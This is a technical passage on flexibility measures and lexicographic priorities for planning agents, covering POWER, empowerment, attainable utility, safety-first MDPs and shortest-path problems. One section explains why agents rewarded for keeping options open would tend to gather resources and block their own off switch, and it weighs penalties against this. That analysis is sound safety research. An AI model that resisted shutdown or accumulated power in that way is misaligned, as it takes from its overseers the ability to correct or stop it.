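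Nehring (1999) gives axioms under which a person maximises expected indirect utility, the value of the best available item averaged over her possible tastes. A planning agent can compute the same quantity if it starts with the probabilities instead of inferring them from choices.

### Best option first, or number of options first

Some economists have tried to rank menus without probabilities. The crudest rule ranks them by the number of items they contain. It follows from three conditions: all one-item menus tie, two items are better than either alone, and adding the same new item to two menus never changes their ranking. Amartya Sen objected to the first condition because it seems absurd to call two people equally free if one may only walk home and the other may only hop home on one leg.

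Two lexicographic rules combine the count with the quality of the best item. One compares the best items first and uses the count to break ties. The other does the reverse. Here are four menus, with each item written as its value to the agent:

| Menu | Rank, best option first | Rank, number of options first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {10, 1} | 1 | 1 |
| {10} | 2 | 4 |
| {9, 8} | 3 | 2 |
| {2, 1} | 4 | 3 |

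Ranking menus by the number of options first places two poor options above one excellent option, which few agents would accept. Ranking by the best option first is harmless if the agent's tastes are certain, but then the extra options don't help it. If its tastes may change, this rule is too strict, because it ranks {10} above a menu of a thousand different items worth 9.99 each. A more cautious rule ranks one menu above another only if the first does at least as well on both criteria and better on at least one. This rule leaves {10} and {9, 8} unranked rather than tied.

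Counting only the options that matter doesn't fully solve the problem. Jones and Sugden call an option significant if some reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else on the menu. Suppose that adding a significant option always improves a menu, that adding an insignificant one leaves it equally good, and that all one-item menus tie. If every reasonable person prefers $x$ to $y$, then {x, y} is better than {y}, {y} ties with {x}, and {x} ties with {x, y}, which is a contradiction. The natural assumption to give up is that all one-item menus tie, which Sen had already disputed.

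### Expected optimal value and POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, apply the idea of expected indirect utility to Markov decision processes. They take a probability distribution $D$ over reward functions $R$, each of which assigns a reward to every state. The average optimal value of a state is the mean of $V_R^*$ over $D$. They adjust it slightly to get a measure they call POWER:

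$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The subtraction removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step, so the measure stays finite as $\gamma$ goes to 1.

Suppose the planner's left road ends at a gate with one end outcome behind it, and the right road ends at a gate with three. The agent passes through the gate in one step, picks an outcome and stays there forever. Each outcome's reward per step is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the agent learns the rewards only at the gate. The best outcome is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times its reward. The factor in front of POWER's definition cancels this multiplier, so POWER at each gate equals the expected best reward for any discount factor.

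For the left gate, that is 1/2. With $n$ outcomes, the chance that all of them fall below $x$ is $x^n$, so the expected best is

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1},$$

which is 3/4 for the right gate. If the tolls are equal, the right road is better by 1/4 per step on average. An agent that knew its goal before the fork could take the best of all four outcomes, for an expected 4/5. Having to choose early therefore costs the agent only 1/20 per step if it goes right.

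POWER also depends on how long the agent can stay in its preferred states. Turner and colleagues describe a state where the agent can either remain or visit a neighbouring state, from which it must return on the next step. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only on every other step. With uniform rewards and $\gamma$ close to 1, the POWER of this state is 7/12, compared with 2/3 if the agent could stay in either state.

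The formula assumes that the agent will play optimally once it has a goal. Turner and colleagues note that in this sense a person has the power to win the lottery, since some choice of ticket would win. They also define a version that uses the policies an agent would actually find. Suppose one state leads to two outcomes that are easy to reach, and another leads to three, two of which each require one specific action out of an astronomically large number. The first state has POWER 2/3 and the second has 3/4, but the second is worth only 1/2 to an agent that will never discover the two rare actions.

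The choice of distribution matters even more. If $D$ contains only a goal that rewards the dead end, then the dead end has the highest POWER. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues consider every way of rearranging the same rewards among the states. For example, rewards of 10, 5, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the four outcomes behind the gates in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the 10 behind the right gate. More generally, if the options from one state include a relabelled copy of the options from another, the first state has more POWER under at least as many rearrangements as the second does. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends this kind of result to many decision procedures that don't optimise, and shows that the majority grows with the amount of power at stake.

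These results weight every rearrangement equally. People who write reward functions don't assign rewards to states at random, so what holds for most rearrangements may not hold for most goals people give agents. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but add that specifying one of the harmless exceptions may be hard.

### More ties under average reward

An action can lead to higher POWER and still be the wrong choice for most goals. In an example by Turner and colleagues, an agent can reach three end states after going north, but only two of them after going north-east. With uniform rewards and $\gamma$ close to 1, the states these moves lead to have POWER 3/4 and 2/3, respectively. But going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour to the two end states that both routes reach. An agent that already knows its goal will therefore usually go north-east, while one that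 has yet to learn its goal does better in the long run by going north.

These probabilities are for Blackwell-optimal policies. Average reward gives different numbers because a detour of finitely many steps doesn't change the gain:

| Criterion | North is optimal | North-east is optimal | Both are optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackwell optimality | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

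For the same reason, Turner and colleagues' theorems about policies with the highest gain, which they call average-optimal, cover where an agent ends up but generally not how it gets there. A robot that tends not to stay in the centre of a room forever may still pass through it or stop there for a while.

An agent that enters a terminal state can never leave, so it has to avoid that state if its best final state lies elsewhere. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, treating death as the terminal state and removing the usual score. If staying alive let the player remain forever in any of 1,000 other states, dying would be uniquely best under at most one in 1,001 rearrangements of distinct rewards. They treat the shutdown of an AI agent in the same way.

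### When several outcomes count as one

The right gate's value of 3/4 depends on the three outcomes having independent rewards. Suppose the outcomes are three mills that differ only in the number painted on the door. If no goal the agent might have depends on that number, the three rewards are always equal. The best of them is then worth the same as a single uniform draw, 1/2 on average, so the two gates tie.

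A modeller who lists the mills as three states and draws a separate reward for each values the right gate at 3/4, which breaks the tie. The value exceeds 1/2 only because the mills are painted differently. If the agent's later goal distinguishes the mills by paint with probability $p$, the right gate is worth $1/2 + p/4$.

The bias can also favour the left road. Suppose the left outcome is a room in which the agent can stand forever on any of nine floor tiles. Counting each tile as a separate end state raises the left gate's value from 1/2 to 9/10, well above the right gate's.

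Duplicating an action does not change POWER. Two buttons that open the same door lead to the same state with the same reward, so the maximum stays the same. Duplicated states are a problem only because the distribution gives them separate rewards. Whether two outcomes are really different thus depends on the goals the agent might have, and a uniform distribution over arbitrary state labels doesn't capture those goals.

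### Reachability, future tasks, attainable utility and empowerment

Reachability depends only on which states the agent can still get to, not on its goals. A discounted version assigns $\gamma^k$ to a state $k$ steps away and 0 to an unreachable state.

In 2020, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a future-task reward, which adds to the agent's reward for its present task the expected value of the best it could do on a later one. In the simplest case, each later task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a particular goal state, so its value is $\gamma^k$ if the goal is $k$ steps away. The future-task reward is then the average discounted reachability of the goal states, weighted by the probability of each task. With four equally likely tasks, one for each outcome, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the left gate is worth 0.225 and the right gate 0.675. The right gate is worth three times as much because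 each task rewards only one outcome. Under independent uniform rewards, POWER is only 50% higher at the right gate than at the left, since a second or third outcome often adds little to the best of the others.

Attainable utility is the best value an agent could achieve on one particular goal, which need not be its own. Turner uses it in a method called attainable utility preservation, which penalises the agent for changing its ability to do a range of auxiliary tasks. A simple form of the modified reward is

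$$r(s,a) - \lambda \sum_i \big|Q_i^*(s,a) - Q_i^*(s,\text{wait})\big|,$$

where $Q_i^*$ is the best attainable value for auxiliary goal $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. At the fork, suppose there is one such goal for each of the four outcomes, worth 1 if the agent can reach it, with delays ignored. Waiting leaves all four within reach. Going left eliminates three and costs $3\lambda$, and going right costs $\lambda$. Turner reports that this kind of penalty produces cautious but effective behavior in small grid worlds even when the auxiliary goals are random.

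Empowerment, a quantity from information theory, is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next $n$ actions and what it observes after them. It measures how much the agent's actions can determine what it will see. In a deterministic world where the agent observes the full state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states it can reach in exactly $n$ steps. The left gate therefore has 0 bits of empowerment and the right gate has $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58.

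| Measure | What goes in, besides the transitions | What comes out | Left gate | Right gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reachability | Horizon or discount factor | The end outcomes within reach | 1 | 3 |
| POWER | Distribution over reward functions, discount factor | Expected best reward per step | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Future-task reward | Probability of each task, discount factor | Expected value of the later task | 0.225 | 0.675 |
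| Attainable utility, for one outcome on the right | That one goal, discount factor | Best value for that goal | 0 | 0.9 |
| Empowerment | Number of steps, what the agent observes | Bits of control | 0 | 1.58 |

Empowerment does not require anyone to specify goals, but Turner and colleagues illustrate two faults with it. One is that it can depend heavily on the chosen number of steps, $n$. For example, if an agent in a hall can enter either of two rooms but must return to the hall on the next step, its empowerment in the hall is 1 bit for odd $n$ and 0 for even $n$.

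It can also miss differences in control over the path. Suppose an agent visits one of two stops in the morning and one of two others in the evening. On one map the morning choice fixes the evening stop, and on another the agent can choose either evening stop. The measure is 1 bit after one step and 1 bit after two on both maps. However, when each stop's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent's best total for the day averages 1.33 with free choice and 1.23 without it. Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring control over whole trajectories might fix such cases, but they consider POWER better suited to Markov decision processes because it uses optimal value directly.

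### Breaking ties with the measure, or adding it to the value

Suppose the planner values its present task first and uses POWER only to break ties. With equal tolls of 2, it takes the right road. If the right toll rises to 2.1, it takes the left road, even if there are a thousand outcomes on the right. An error of one billionth that makes the right toll look higher has the same effect. Using POWER as a tie-breaker never makes the planner do worse on its present task, but it rarely affects the planner's choice where exact ties are rare.

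The alternative is to add POWER to the present value with a positive weight $w$. The right road then gains $0.25w$, which outweighs an extra toll of 0.1 if $w$ is above 0.4. With uniform rewards, POWER lies between 1/2 and 1, so the planner never gives up more than $w/2$ of present value for it. Empowerment has no such limit, since each doubling of the number of reachable states adds one bit.

An agent that can put a probability on receiving a later goal can calculate the weight instead of choosing it arbitrarily. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it will get a new goal after the present task, with 20 steps to pursue it at the chosen outcome. Ignoring discounting, flexibility adds $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ times POWER to its expected total, so $w = 2$. At that weight, the right road is worth an extra toll of up to 0.5, but an agent that used POWER only to break ties would refuse to pay even 0.1.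 Using POWER only to break ties makes more sense when the chance of a new goal is negligible, or when a designer wants to guarantee that POWER never interferes with the task.

### The objection that flexibility rewards control

An agent that values its own options has a reason to acquire money, tools and freedom from interference, which all leave more options open, and to avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues argue that average-optimal agents would generally prevent their own deactivation if they could. They also conjecture that optimal agents with $\gamma$ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. An explicit bonus for POWER would give an agent these incentives even if its task did not.

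Using the measure only as a tie-breaker doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an agent has finished its task and will get no more reward whether it is on or off. The two options tie, so the agent prefers to stay on because that keeps more outcomes within reach. If blocking the off switch doesn't reduce its reward, the agent will block it even if keeping options open is its lowest priority.

Turner's penalty treats gains in ability as changes too. An agent that finds a ladder to five new outcomes gets a higher POWER score for climbing it, but under attainable utility preservation it may pay a penalty. If waiting would lead to shutdown, then blocking the switch raises what the agent can attain compared with waiting, and the penalty counts against it. This protection depends on what waiting leads to and on the size of $\lambda$, since a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty. (One proposed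 shutdown design makes attainable utility a separate level in a strict order of priorities.)

Krakovna and colleagues add a similar comparison to the future-task reward. The agent gets credit for a later task only to the extent that it could also have completed the task after doing nothing. It therefore gains nothing from making new tasks possible, but it still loses credit if it makes existing ones impossible.

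Another reply is to measure people's options instead of the agent's. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in games in which agents that minimised a human player's empowerment became adversaries, and others in which agents that maximised it became helpful companions. They also say it is still unclear when an agent's pursuit of POWER reduces the power of others. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective for AI agents that aggregates the power of many people over a wide range of possible goals. The objective accounts for people's limited rationality and favours a more equal distribution of power.

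When there are several people, it matters whose options are measured. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) placed an assistant in grid worlds with more than one person and found that maximising one person's empowerment could substantially reduce another's influence and rewards. Aggregating over everyone includes the people left out, but someone still has to decide how to weigh one person's loss of options against another's gain, and which options are different enough to count separately.

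## The axioms and value function behind strict priority

An agent that ranks policies by gain and then by bias, or that uses POWER only to break ties, compares lists of numbers. In the standard theory of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, four axioms about preferences imply that one number per outcome is enough. An agent with strict priorities can satisfy all the axioms except continuity.

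### What continuity contributes

The axioms are about lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The notation $p \succsim q$ means that the agent considers $p$ at least as good as $q$, $p \succ q$ means that it considers $p$ strictly better, and $p \approx q$ means that the two tie.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $p \succsim q$ or $q \succsim p$.
- Transitivity: if $p \succsim q$ and $q \succsim r$, then $p \succsim r$.
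- Independence: mixing $q$ and $r$ with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if $p \succsim q \succsim r$, there is a probability $\alpha$ for which $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \approx q$.

Suppose a traveller prefers reaching the mill tonight to spending the night at the dead end, and prefers either to drowning at a ford. Continuity requires some gamble between the mill and drowning to be exactly as good as the dead end. If that gamble has a 0.999 chance of the mill, and we assign utility 1 to the mill and 0 to drowning, then the dead end has utility 0.999.

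Independence extends these numbers to lotteries. In a lottery with equal chances of the mill and the dead end, the traveller can swap the dead end for its equivalent gamble. That leaves a 0.9995 chance of the mill and a 0.0005 chance of drowning, so the lottery is worth 0.9995, the average of 1 and 0.999. The same swap works for any lottery, so an agent that meets all four axioms maximises expected utility. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

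Now suppose the traveller refuses any risk of drowning for the sake of a better bed. Any gamble with $\alpha$ below 1 is worse than the dead end, while $\alpha = 1$ gives the mill for certain, which is better. No value of $\alpha$ gives a tie, so continuity fails, though the other three axioms still hold. Continuity therefore adds a rate of exchange between any two differences in value. Most people seem to have such a rate even where death is involved, since they will cross a busy road to buy a better coffee.

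### From one number to a list

No formula can turn this traveller's ranking into a single number, and the economist Gérard Debreu showed why in 1954. Take all pairs $(x, y)$ of real numbers, ordered by $x$ first and $y$ second, and suppose that a function $f$ gave higher numbers to better pairs. For each $x$, the pair $(x, 1)$ is better than $(x, 0)$, so the interval between $f(x,0)$ and $f(x,1)$ contains a rational number. If $x'$ is larger than $x$, then $(x', 0)$ is better than $(x, 1)$, so the interval for $x'$ lies entirely above the interval for $x$. Each real number $x$ could therefore be matched with a different rational number, which is impossible because the rationals are countable and the real numbers are not.

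The traveller's lotteries contain such pairs, where $x$ is the probability of not drowning and $y$ is the chance of the mill for someone who doesn't drown. If the traveller only had to choose among 20 fixed routes, the numbers from 1 to 20 would represent the ranking, but averaging them would give wrong answers for lotteries between routes.

Melvin Hausner showed, also in 1954, that if an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, they can be represented by giving each outcome a list of numbers instead of a single number. The list for a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' lists, entry by entry, and the agent compares lists lexicographically. With $n$ outcomes, $n - 1$ entries are always enough. For the traveller, the lists could be (0, 1) for the mill, (0, 0) for the dead end and (−1, 0) for drowning.

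The ranking of options determines these lists less tightly than it determines ordinary utilities. It stays the same if we change any entry's zero or unit, and also if we add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. For example, adding five times the first entry to the second turns (1, 0) and (0, 3) into (1, 5) and (0, 3). The ranking is unchanged, but the order of the second entries has reversed. Comparing second entries is therefore meaningful only between options that tie on the first.

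### Adding up a sequence of events

Hausner's theorem covers a single choice with a final outcome, but a planning agent faces a sequence of events. Shakerinava and colleagues work out which lexicographic value functions suit that case. They add an axiom called memorylessness, which requires that putting any given event $e$ in front of the possible continuations either leaves the ranking of every pair unchanged or makes all of them tie. In the second case $e$ is terminal, because nothing after it matters to the agent. A diner who always wants whatever she did not eat yesterday violates the axiom if the events are just "fish" and "meat".

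The value function follows almost at once. Let $\tau$ be a continuation and $e \cdot \tau$ the same continuation with $e$ in front. If $e$ is not terminal, $u(\tau)$ and $u(e \cdot \tau)$ represent the same ranking of continuations. Two utilities for the same ranking can differ only by the permitted changes of zero and unit and by multiples of earlier entries. Hence

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\,u(\tau).$$

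Here $r(e)$ is a list of rewards, one for each priority. The multiplier $\Gamma(e)$ is a matrix with positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros above it, so later entries never influence earlier ones. For a terminal event, $\Gamma(e)$ is zero instead. With only one entry, the formula reduces to a reward plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. Earlier work usually assumed a diagonal $\Gamma$, in which each priority has its own discount factor and no entry affects another.

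Shakerinava and colleagues state that the lists always have finite length, but this needs a further assumption because there are infinitely many sequences. Suppose the only event is a blow on the head, and any chance of one more blow outweighs every difference among smaller numbers of blows. To compare two lotteries, the agent finds the largest number of blows whose probability differs between them and picks the lottery where that number is less likely. This ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and memorylessness, but no finite list can represent it. The missing assumption does not affect their model of safety, which needs only two entries.

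### Putting safety first

In that model, one outcome, $o^\dagger$, is infinitely bad. The Safety First axiom requires that for any lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes, and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \prec q.$$

In other words, even the best safe prospect becomes worse than the worst one if it carries any chance of $o^\dagger$, however tiny.

Together with independence, Safety First makes the probability of safety the agent's first priority. Suppose one lottery is safe with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. They share a 0.1 chance of disaster, which independence allows the agent to ignore. In the remaining 0.9, the first lottery is always safe and the second still has a 1 in 9 chance of disaster, so Safety First ranks the first lottery higher. If the lotteries are equally likely to be safe, independence allows the agent to ignore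 the disaster in both and compare only their safe parts.

Among safe outcomes continuity still holds, so each has an ordinary utility $u'$. A safe outcome $o$ gets the list $(0, u'(o))$ and the disaster gets $(-1, 0)$. A lottery that is safe with probability $\alpha$, and then gives the safe lottery $p$, has the average list

$$(\alpha - 1,\; \alpha\, u'(p)).$$

For example, take a 1/3 chance of disaster, a 1/2 chance of an outcome worth 8 and a 1/6 chance of one worth 4. The probability of safety $\alpha$ is 2/3, the average utility given safety is 7, and the list is (−1/3, 14/3). The factor $\alpha$ in the second entry doesn't affect the ranking, because the agent compares second entries only when both options have the same $\alpha$.

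For sequences, the same reasoning gives, for any event that is not terminal,

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = \big(u_1(\tau),\; (1 + u_1(\tau))\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big).$$

The term $1 + u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the run is safe. Suppose the agent collects a reward of 10 now, then faces a continuation that is safe with probability 0.9 and gives a reward of 5 if it is safe. Without discounting, the continuation's list is (−0.1, 4.5) and the whole run's is (−0.1, 13.5), where 13.5 is 0.9 × 10 + 4.5, or 0.9 times the full reward of 15. Reward collected before a disaster therefore does not count if the disaster occurs.

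The first entry must pass from step to step without any discount. All unsafe runs are equally bad, so a disaster must have the value (−1, 0) whether it comes now or after ten harmless events, and only a multiplier of exactly 1 keeps the first entry at −1.

The model is also limited because it treats all disasters as equally bad. If an agent cannot avoid an unsafe outcome, all its options have the list (−1, 0), so injuring one person ties with injuring a thousand. Grading disasters by severity requires more entries in the list, or a finite rate of exchange among them.

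### A four-step example

In Shakerinava and colleagues' four-step grid, the 0.1 risk of disaster comes from leaving a coloured square, while gray squares are safe and pay rewards. Suppose that going right from the green square leads through another coloured square and then to two gray ones that pay 20 each, while going left leads to three gray squares that pay 1 each. From the red square, both directions lead straight to three gray squares, which pay 1 each on the left and 20 each on the right. (These routes and rewards are made up, and there is no discounting.)

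The agent works backwards. On the right-hand route from green, the two gray squares are worth (0, 40). Leaving the coloured square before them gives $0.9 \times (0, 40) + 0.1 \times (-1, 0) = (-0.1, 36)$. Leaving the green square gives $0.9 \times (-0.1, 36) + 0.1 \times (-1, 0) = (-0.19, 32.4)$.

| Start and direction | Probability of safety | Reward if safe | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
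| Green, left | 0.90 | 3 | (−0.10, 2.7) |
| Green, right | 0.81 | 40 | (−0.19, 32.4) |
| Red, left | 0.90 | 3 | (−0.10, 2.7) |
| Red, right | 0.90 | 60 | (−0.10, 54) |

The agent goes left from green, however large the reward on the right. From red, the first entries are equal, so the agent compares rewards and goes right. This tie is exact because both routes leave exactly one coloured square. If the risk on the left were 0.0999 instead of 0.1, the agent would go left from red too and give up 57 units of reward.

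### Greedy policies and the multiplier of 1

Shakerinava and colleagues extend the fundamental theorem of MDPs to lexicographic MDPs, where the values of $Q^*$ are lists. They prove that in a finite lexicographic MDP, a policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when it is greedy for $Q^*$.

The proof handles one entry at a time. The first entry alone defines an ordinary MDP, whose optimal policies are those that use only actions with the highest first Q-value. The agent deletes all other actions. Every policy in the smaller MDP is optimal on the first entry, so the first entry's contribution to the second through $\Gamma$ is a fixed number, which the agent can add to the reward. The second entry then defines an ordinary MDP too. The agent repeats the procedure for each later entry, and any action that remains at the end is optimal.

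For this argument, the theorem assumes that every number on the diagonal of $\Gamma(e)$ is below 1. In the safety model, the first of these numbers is exactly 1, so the theorem as stated in the May 2025 preprint doesn't cover the case Shakerinava and colleagues built the model for. The difficulty arises when a run may go on forever. It doesn't affect the grid, where the number of steps is fixed and the agent can work backwards from the last one whatever the multipliers are.

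Lowering the first multiplier to 0.99 would satisfy the assumption but change the agent's preferences. A 0.10 risk of disaster eleven steps from now would count as 0.0895, so an agent that is supposed to put safety first would choose it over a 0.09 risk now, accepting more danger in order to delay it.

The result still holds if an endless run without a disaster counts as safe, but it needs a different argument. A state's minimum risk is the lowest probability of disaster achievable from it. Every greedy action keeps the expected minimum risk unchanged. So after any number of steps, the probability that a disaster has already happened, plus the expected minimum risk still ahead, equals the minimum risk at the start. The risk still ahead cannot be negative, so the probability of a disaster so far never exceeds the minimum risk at the start, however long the run lasts. A greedy policy therefore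 achieves the minimum. If the second multiplier is below 1, the rest of the proof is unchanged.

The argument fails if a run counts as safe only once it has reached a safe exit. Suppose an agent can leave through such an exit for a reward of 5, or stay for a reward of 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.9 on rewards. Staying one more step never reduces its best chance of leaving later, so both actions tie on safety. Staying for $n$ steps and then leaving is worth $10 - 5 \times 0.9^n$, which rises with $n$, so the greedy agent stays forever and fails on its first priority. Shakerinava and colleagues define preferences only over finite sequences, so whoever uses the model has to decide how endless runs count.

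A program that learns from experience has only estimates of its Q-values, so it cannot simply delete every action that falls short on the first entry. In *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first multi-objective learning algorithm with proven regret guarantees (regret is the total reward lost compared with the best policy). They assume that transition probabilities and rewards have a linear structure. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply the safety-first order to machines that must learn entirely from data collected beforehand, because an accident during training would be unacceptable. They argue that methods which balance safety against reward often have nothing in their structure to stop safety from drifting.

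### Why constraints can require a coin flip

A more common way to handle safety is a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises reward subject to a limit on some expected cost, such as the probability of disaster. Here is what such an agent would do at the green square.

| Limit on the risk | Choice | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | none allowed | none |
| 0.10 | left | 2.7 |
| 0.145 | left or right, by a fair coin | 17.55 |
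| 0.20 | right | 32.4 |

With a risk limit of 0.145, going right is too risky, and going left is below the limit. The coin flip has an average risk of exactly 0.145 and more than six times the reward of going left, so the best policy has to randomise.

Under a strict order, randomizing never helps. The list for a mixture is the average of the two options' lists, and an average can't rank above the better of the two. This follows from independence, which the constrained agent violates. It ranks the coin flip between left and right above going left for certain. Independence would then require it to rank right above left, but it doesn't, because right breaks the limit. Shakerinava and colleagues conclude that dropping continuity alone preserves the main properties of optimal policies, and they trace the different behavior of constrained MDPs to the loss of independence as well.

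A constrained agent's best action can also depend on how it got to a state. Suppose it starts elsewhere, reaches the green square half the time and is otherwise safe. Going right from green then adds 0.095 to the total risk, which is within the limit, so it always goes right. If it starts at green, it flips the coin instead. Under a strict order, the agent goes left in both cases.

As the table's first row shows, the constrained problem has no solution if no policy satisfies the limit, whereas the strict order still selects the least risky policy. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein make the same comparison in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, for problems in which an agent has to reach a goal. (They also show that randomized policies become useful again once a lexicographic planner may give up a little of its first objective.) When a completely safe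 policy exists, a limit of zero gives the same result as the strict order. Otherwise, the designer has to know in advance how much safety is attainable to set a limit the agent can meet.

### Expected cost as a tie-breaker for tail risk

Ties are common when the first criterion depends on only a small part of what a policy does, so the second criterion then has more influence. One such first criterion is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at the 10% level is the average loss over the worst 10% of runs. Cautious planners minimise it to guard against very bad results.

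Suppose a driver finds a bridge closed with probability 0.1 and must then take a detour that costs 100. If the bridge is open, the driver can choose from three roads. The slow road costs 60 and the main road costs 20. The shortcut costs 5 with probability 0.95 and 150 with probability 0.05.

| Plan if the bridge is open | CVaR at 10% | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow road | 100 | 64 |
| Main road | 100 | 28 |
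| Shortcut | 122.5 | 21.0 |

With the slow road or the main road, the worst 10% of runs are exactly those with the closed bridge, so the CVaR is 100 for both. A planner that minimises only CVaR may therefore take the slow road, even though this more than doubles the expected cost. A lexicographic planner first finds the lowest achievable CVaR and then minimises expected cost among the policies that achieve it. It takes the main road rather than the shortcut, which has the lowest expected cost but a 4.5% overall chance of costing 150.

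The tie comes from how CVaR is defined. Once the driver knows the bridge is open, any way of finishing the trip that is certain to cost 100 or less leaves the CVaR at 100. Choosing among these by the second criterion can lower the cost of 90% of the runs without making the worst ones any worse.

This ordering is lexicographic, but Hausner's theorem does not cover it, because CVaR violates independence. Suppose the only open roads were the shortcut and a road that costs 80 for certain. After crossing the bridge, the driver would prefer the shortcut, because its CVaR is 77.5 against 80 for the other road. At the start of the trip, when the bridge might still be closed, the driver would prefer the certain road, which gives a CVaR of 100 against 122.5 for the shortcut. A driver who plans at the start and recalculates after crossing the bridge would therefore abandon the plan. To carry out the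 original plan, the driver must keep judging each road by its effect on the cost of the whole trip, including the case of a closed bridge, which can no longer happen. The road's Q-value from the present state is not enough for this, so the theorem about greedy policies does not apply either.

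## Strict priority when outcomes are uncertain

A planner that maximises its probability of success and uses cost only to break ties will accept any increase in cost for any increase in that probability. Suppose one route to the mill succeeds with probability 0.9001 and costs 1,000,000, while another succeeds with probability 0.9000 and costs 10. The planner takes the first route. Over 10,000 trips, it reaches the mill one more time on average than it would by the second route, at an additional cost of almost 10 billion.

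### Reaching the goal first, cost second

This rule comes from work on stochastic shortest path problems, in which an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, without discounting. The standard theory assumes that some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state. That assumption fails when there are dead ends, states from which no policy can reach the goal. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) describes how to find them. The planner sets the cost of reaching the goal to −1 and all other costs to 0, so that minimising expected cost maximises the chance of reaching the goal. The dead ends are the states where the lowest expected cost is 0.

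If every policy has some chance of hitting a dead end, and costs keep accumulating there, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so even obviously bad policies tie with good ones. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, break this tie by comparing policies lexicographically, first by their probability of reaching the goal and then by their average cost over the runs that reach it.

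Their example is an ascent of Mount Everest, where climbers may place infinite value on their own lives. According to Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability in SSPs*, Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed the same ordering in 2012, and Trevizan and others also minimised cost among the policies with the highest chance of success in a 2017 paper.

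The planner can solve the problem one criterion at a time, as in the proof for lexicographic MDPs. When it minimises cost among the actions with the best goal probability, it has to use transition probabilities conditional on eventual success. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state $x$, from which success is certain and costs 10 more, or to state $y$, from which success has probability 0.8 and costs 20 more. The overall probability of success is 0.9. Of the successful runs, 0.5/0.9 pass through $x$ and 0.4/0.9 through $y$, so the expected further cost is about 14.4. A plain average of 10 and 20 would give 15, because it ignores the runs that fail from $y$.

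The rule ignores costs on failed runs. For example, two plans might each succeed with probability 0.9. One costs 10 when it succeeds and 1,000 when it fails, and the other costs 11 either way. The rule picks the first, although its average cost over all runs is 109.

The rule also treats all failures alike, which makes Everest an awkward example. A climber who stays at home cannot reach the summit, so the rule ranks staying at home below an ascent with a one in a million chance of success and near-certain death. The rule protects her life only if the goal includes survival. If getting home alive is enough to meet the goal, she is certain to succeed by staying at home, so she never climbs.

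Kolobov and colleagues also consider problems in which failure has a finite penalty. The agent can give up at any point and incur a penalty $D$. Their example is a concert in another city, where missing it costs no more than the ticket. The size of $D$ determines how much extra cost the agent will accept for a higher chance of success. If the agent incurs each route's cost whether or not it succeeds, it prefers the higher-cost route to the mill only when $D$ is above about 10 billion. But minimising expected cost alone can now leave ties that ought to be broken. In one of their small problems, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time. With $D = 4$, both have an expected cost of 3. A planner that used goal probability as its tie-breaker would take the reliable one.

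### GUBS: priority among outcomes, trade-offs among policies

Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, prove that an agent following the goal-first rule can accept an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small increase in the chance of success. They illustrate this with a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. She can walk some distance upstream and swim, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. Each attempted stroke moves her across with probability 0.8 and otherwise carries her downstream. If she needs five successful strokes, each failure carries her one metre downstream, and she has already walked 100 metres up from the waterfall, then her chance of going over it if she swims is about $2 \times 10^{-64}$, but under the rule she must still walk on to the bridge.

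Their alternative is called GUBS, for Goals with Utility-Based Semantics. It gives each run the utility

$$U = u(C) + K_g\,\beta,$$

where $C$ is the total cost of the run and $\beta$ is 1 if the run reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The function $u$ falls as cost rises but stays between two limits, $U_{\min}$ and $U_{\max}$. If $K_g$ is larger than $U_{\max} - U_{\min}$, any run that reaches the goal is better than any run that fails, whatever they cost. The agent then ranks policies by expected utility, so it can accept a slightly lower chance of success in exchange for a large saving. GUBS satisfies the continuity axiom, which the goal-first rule violates.

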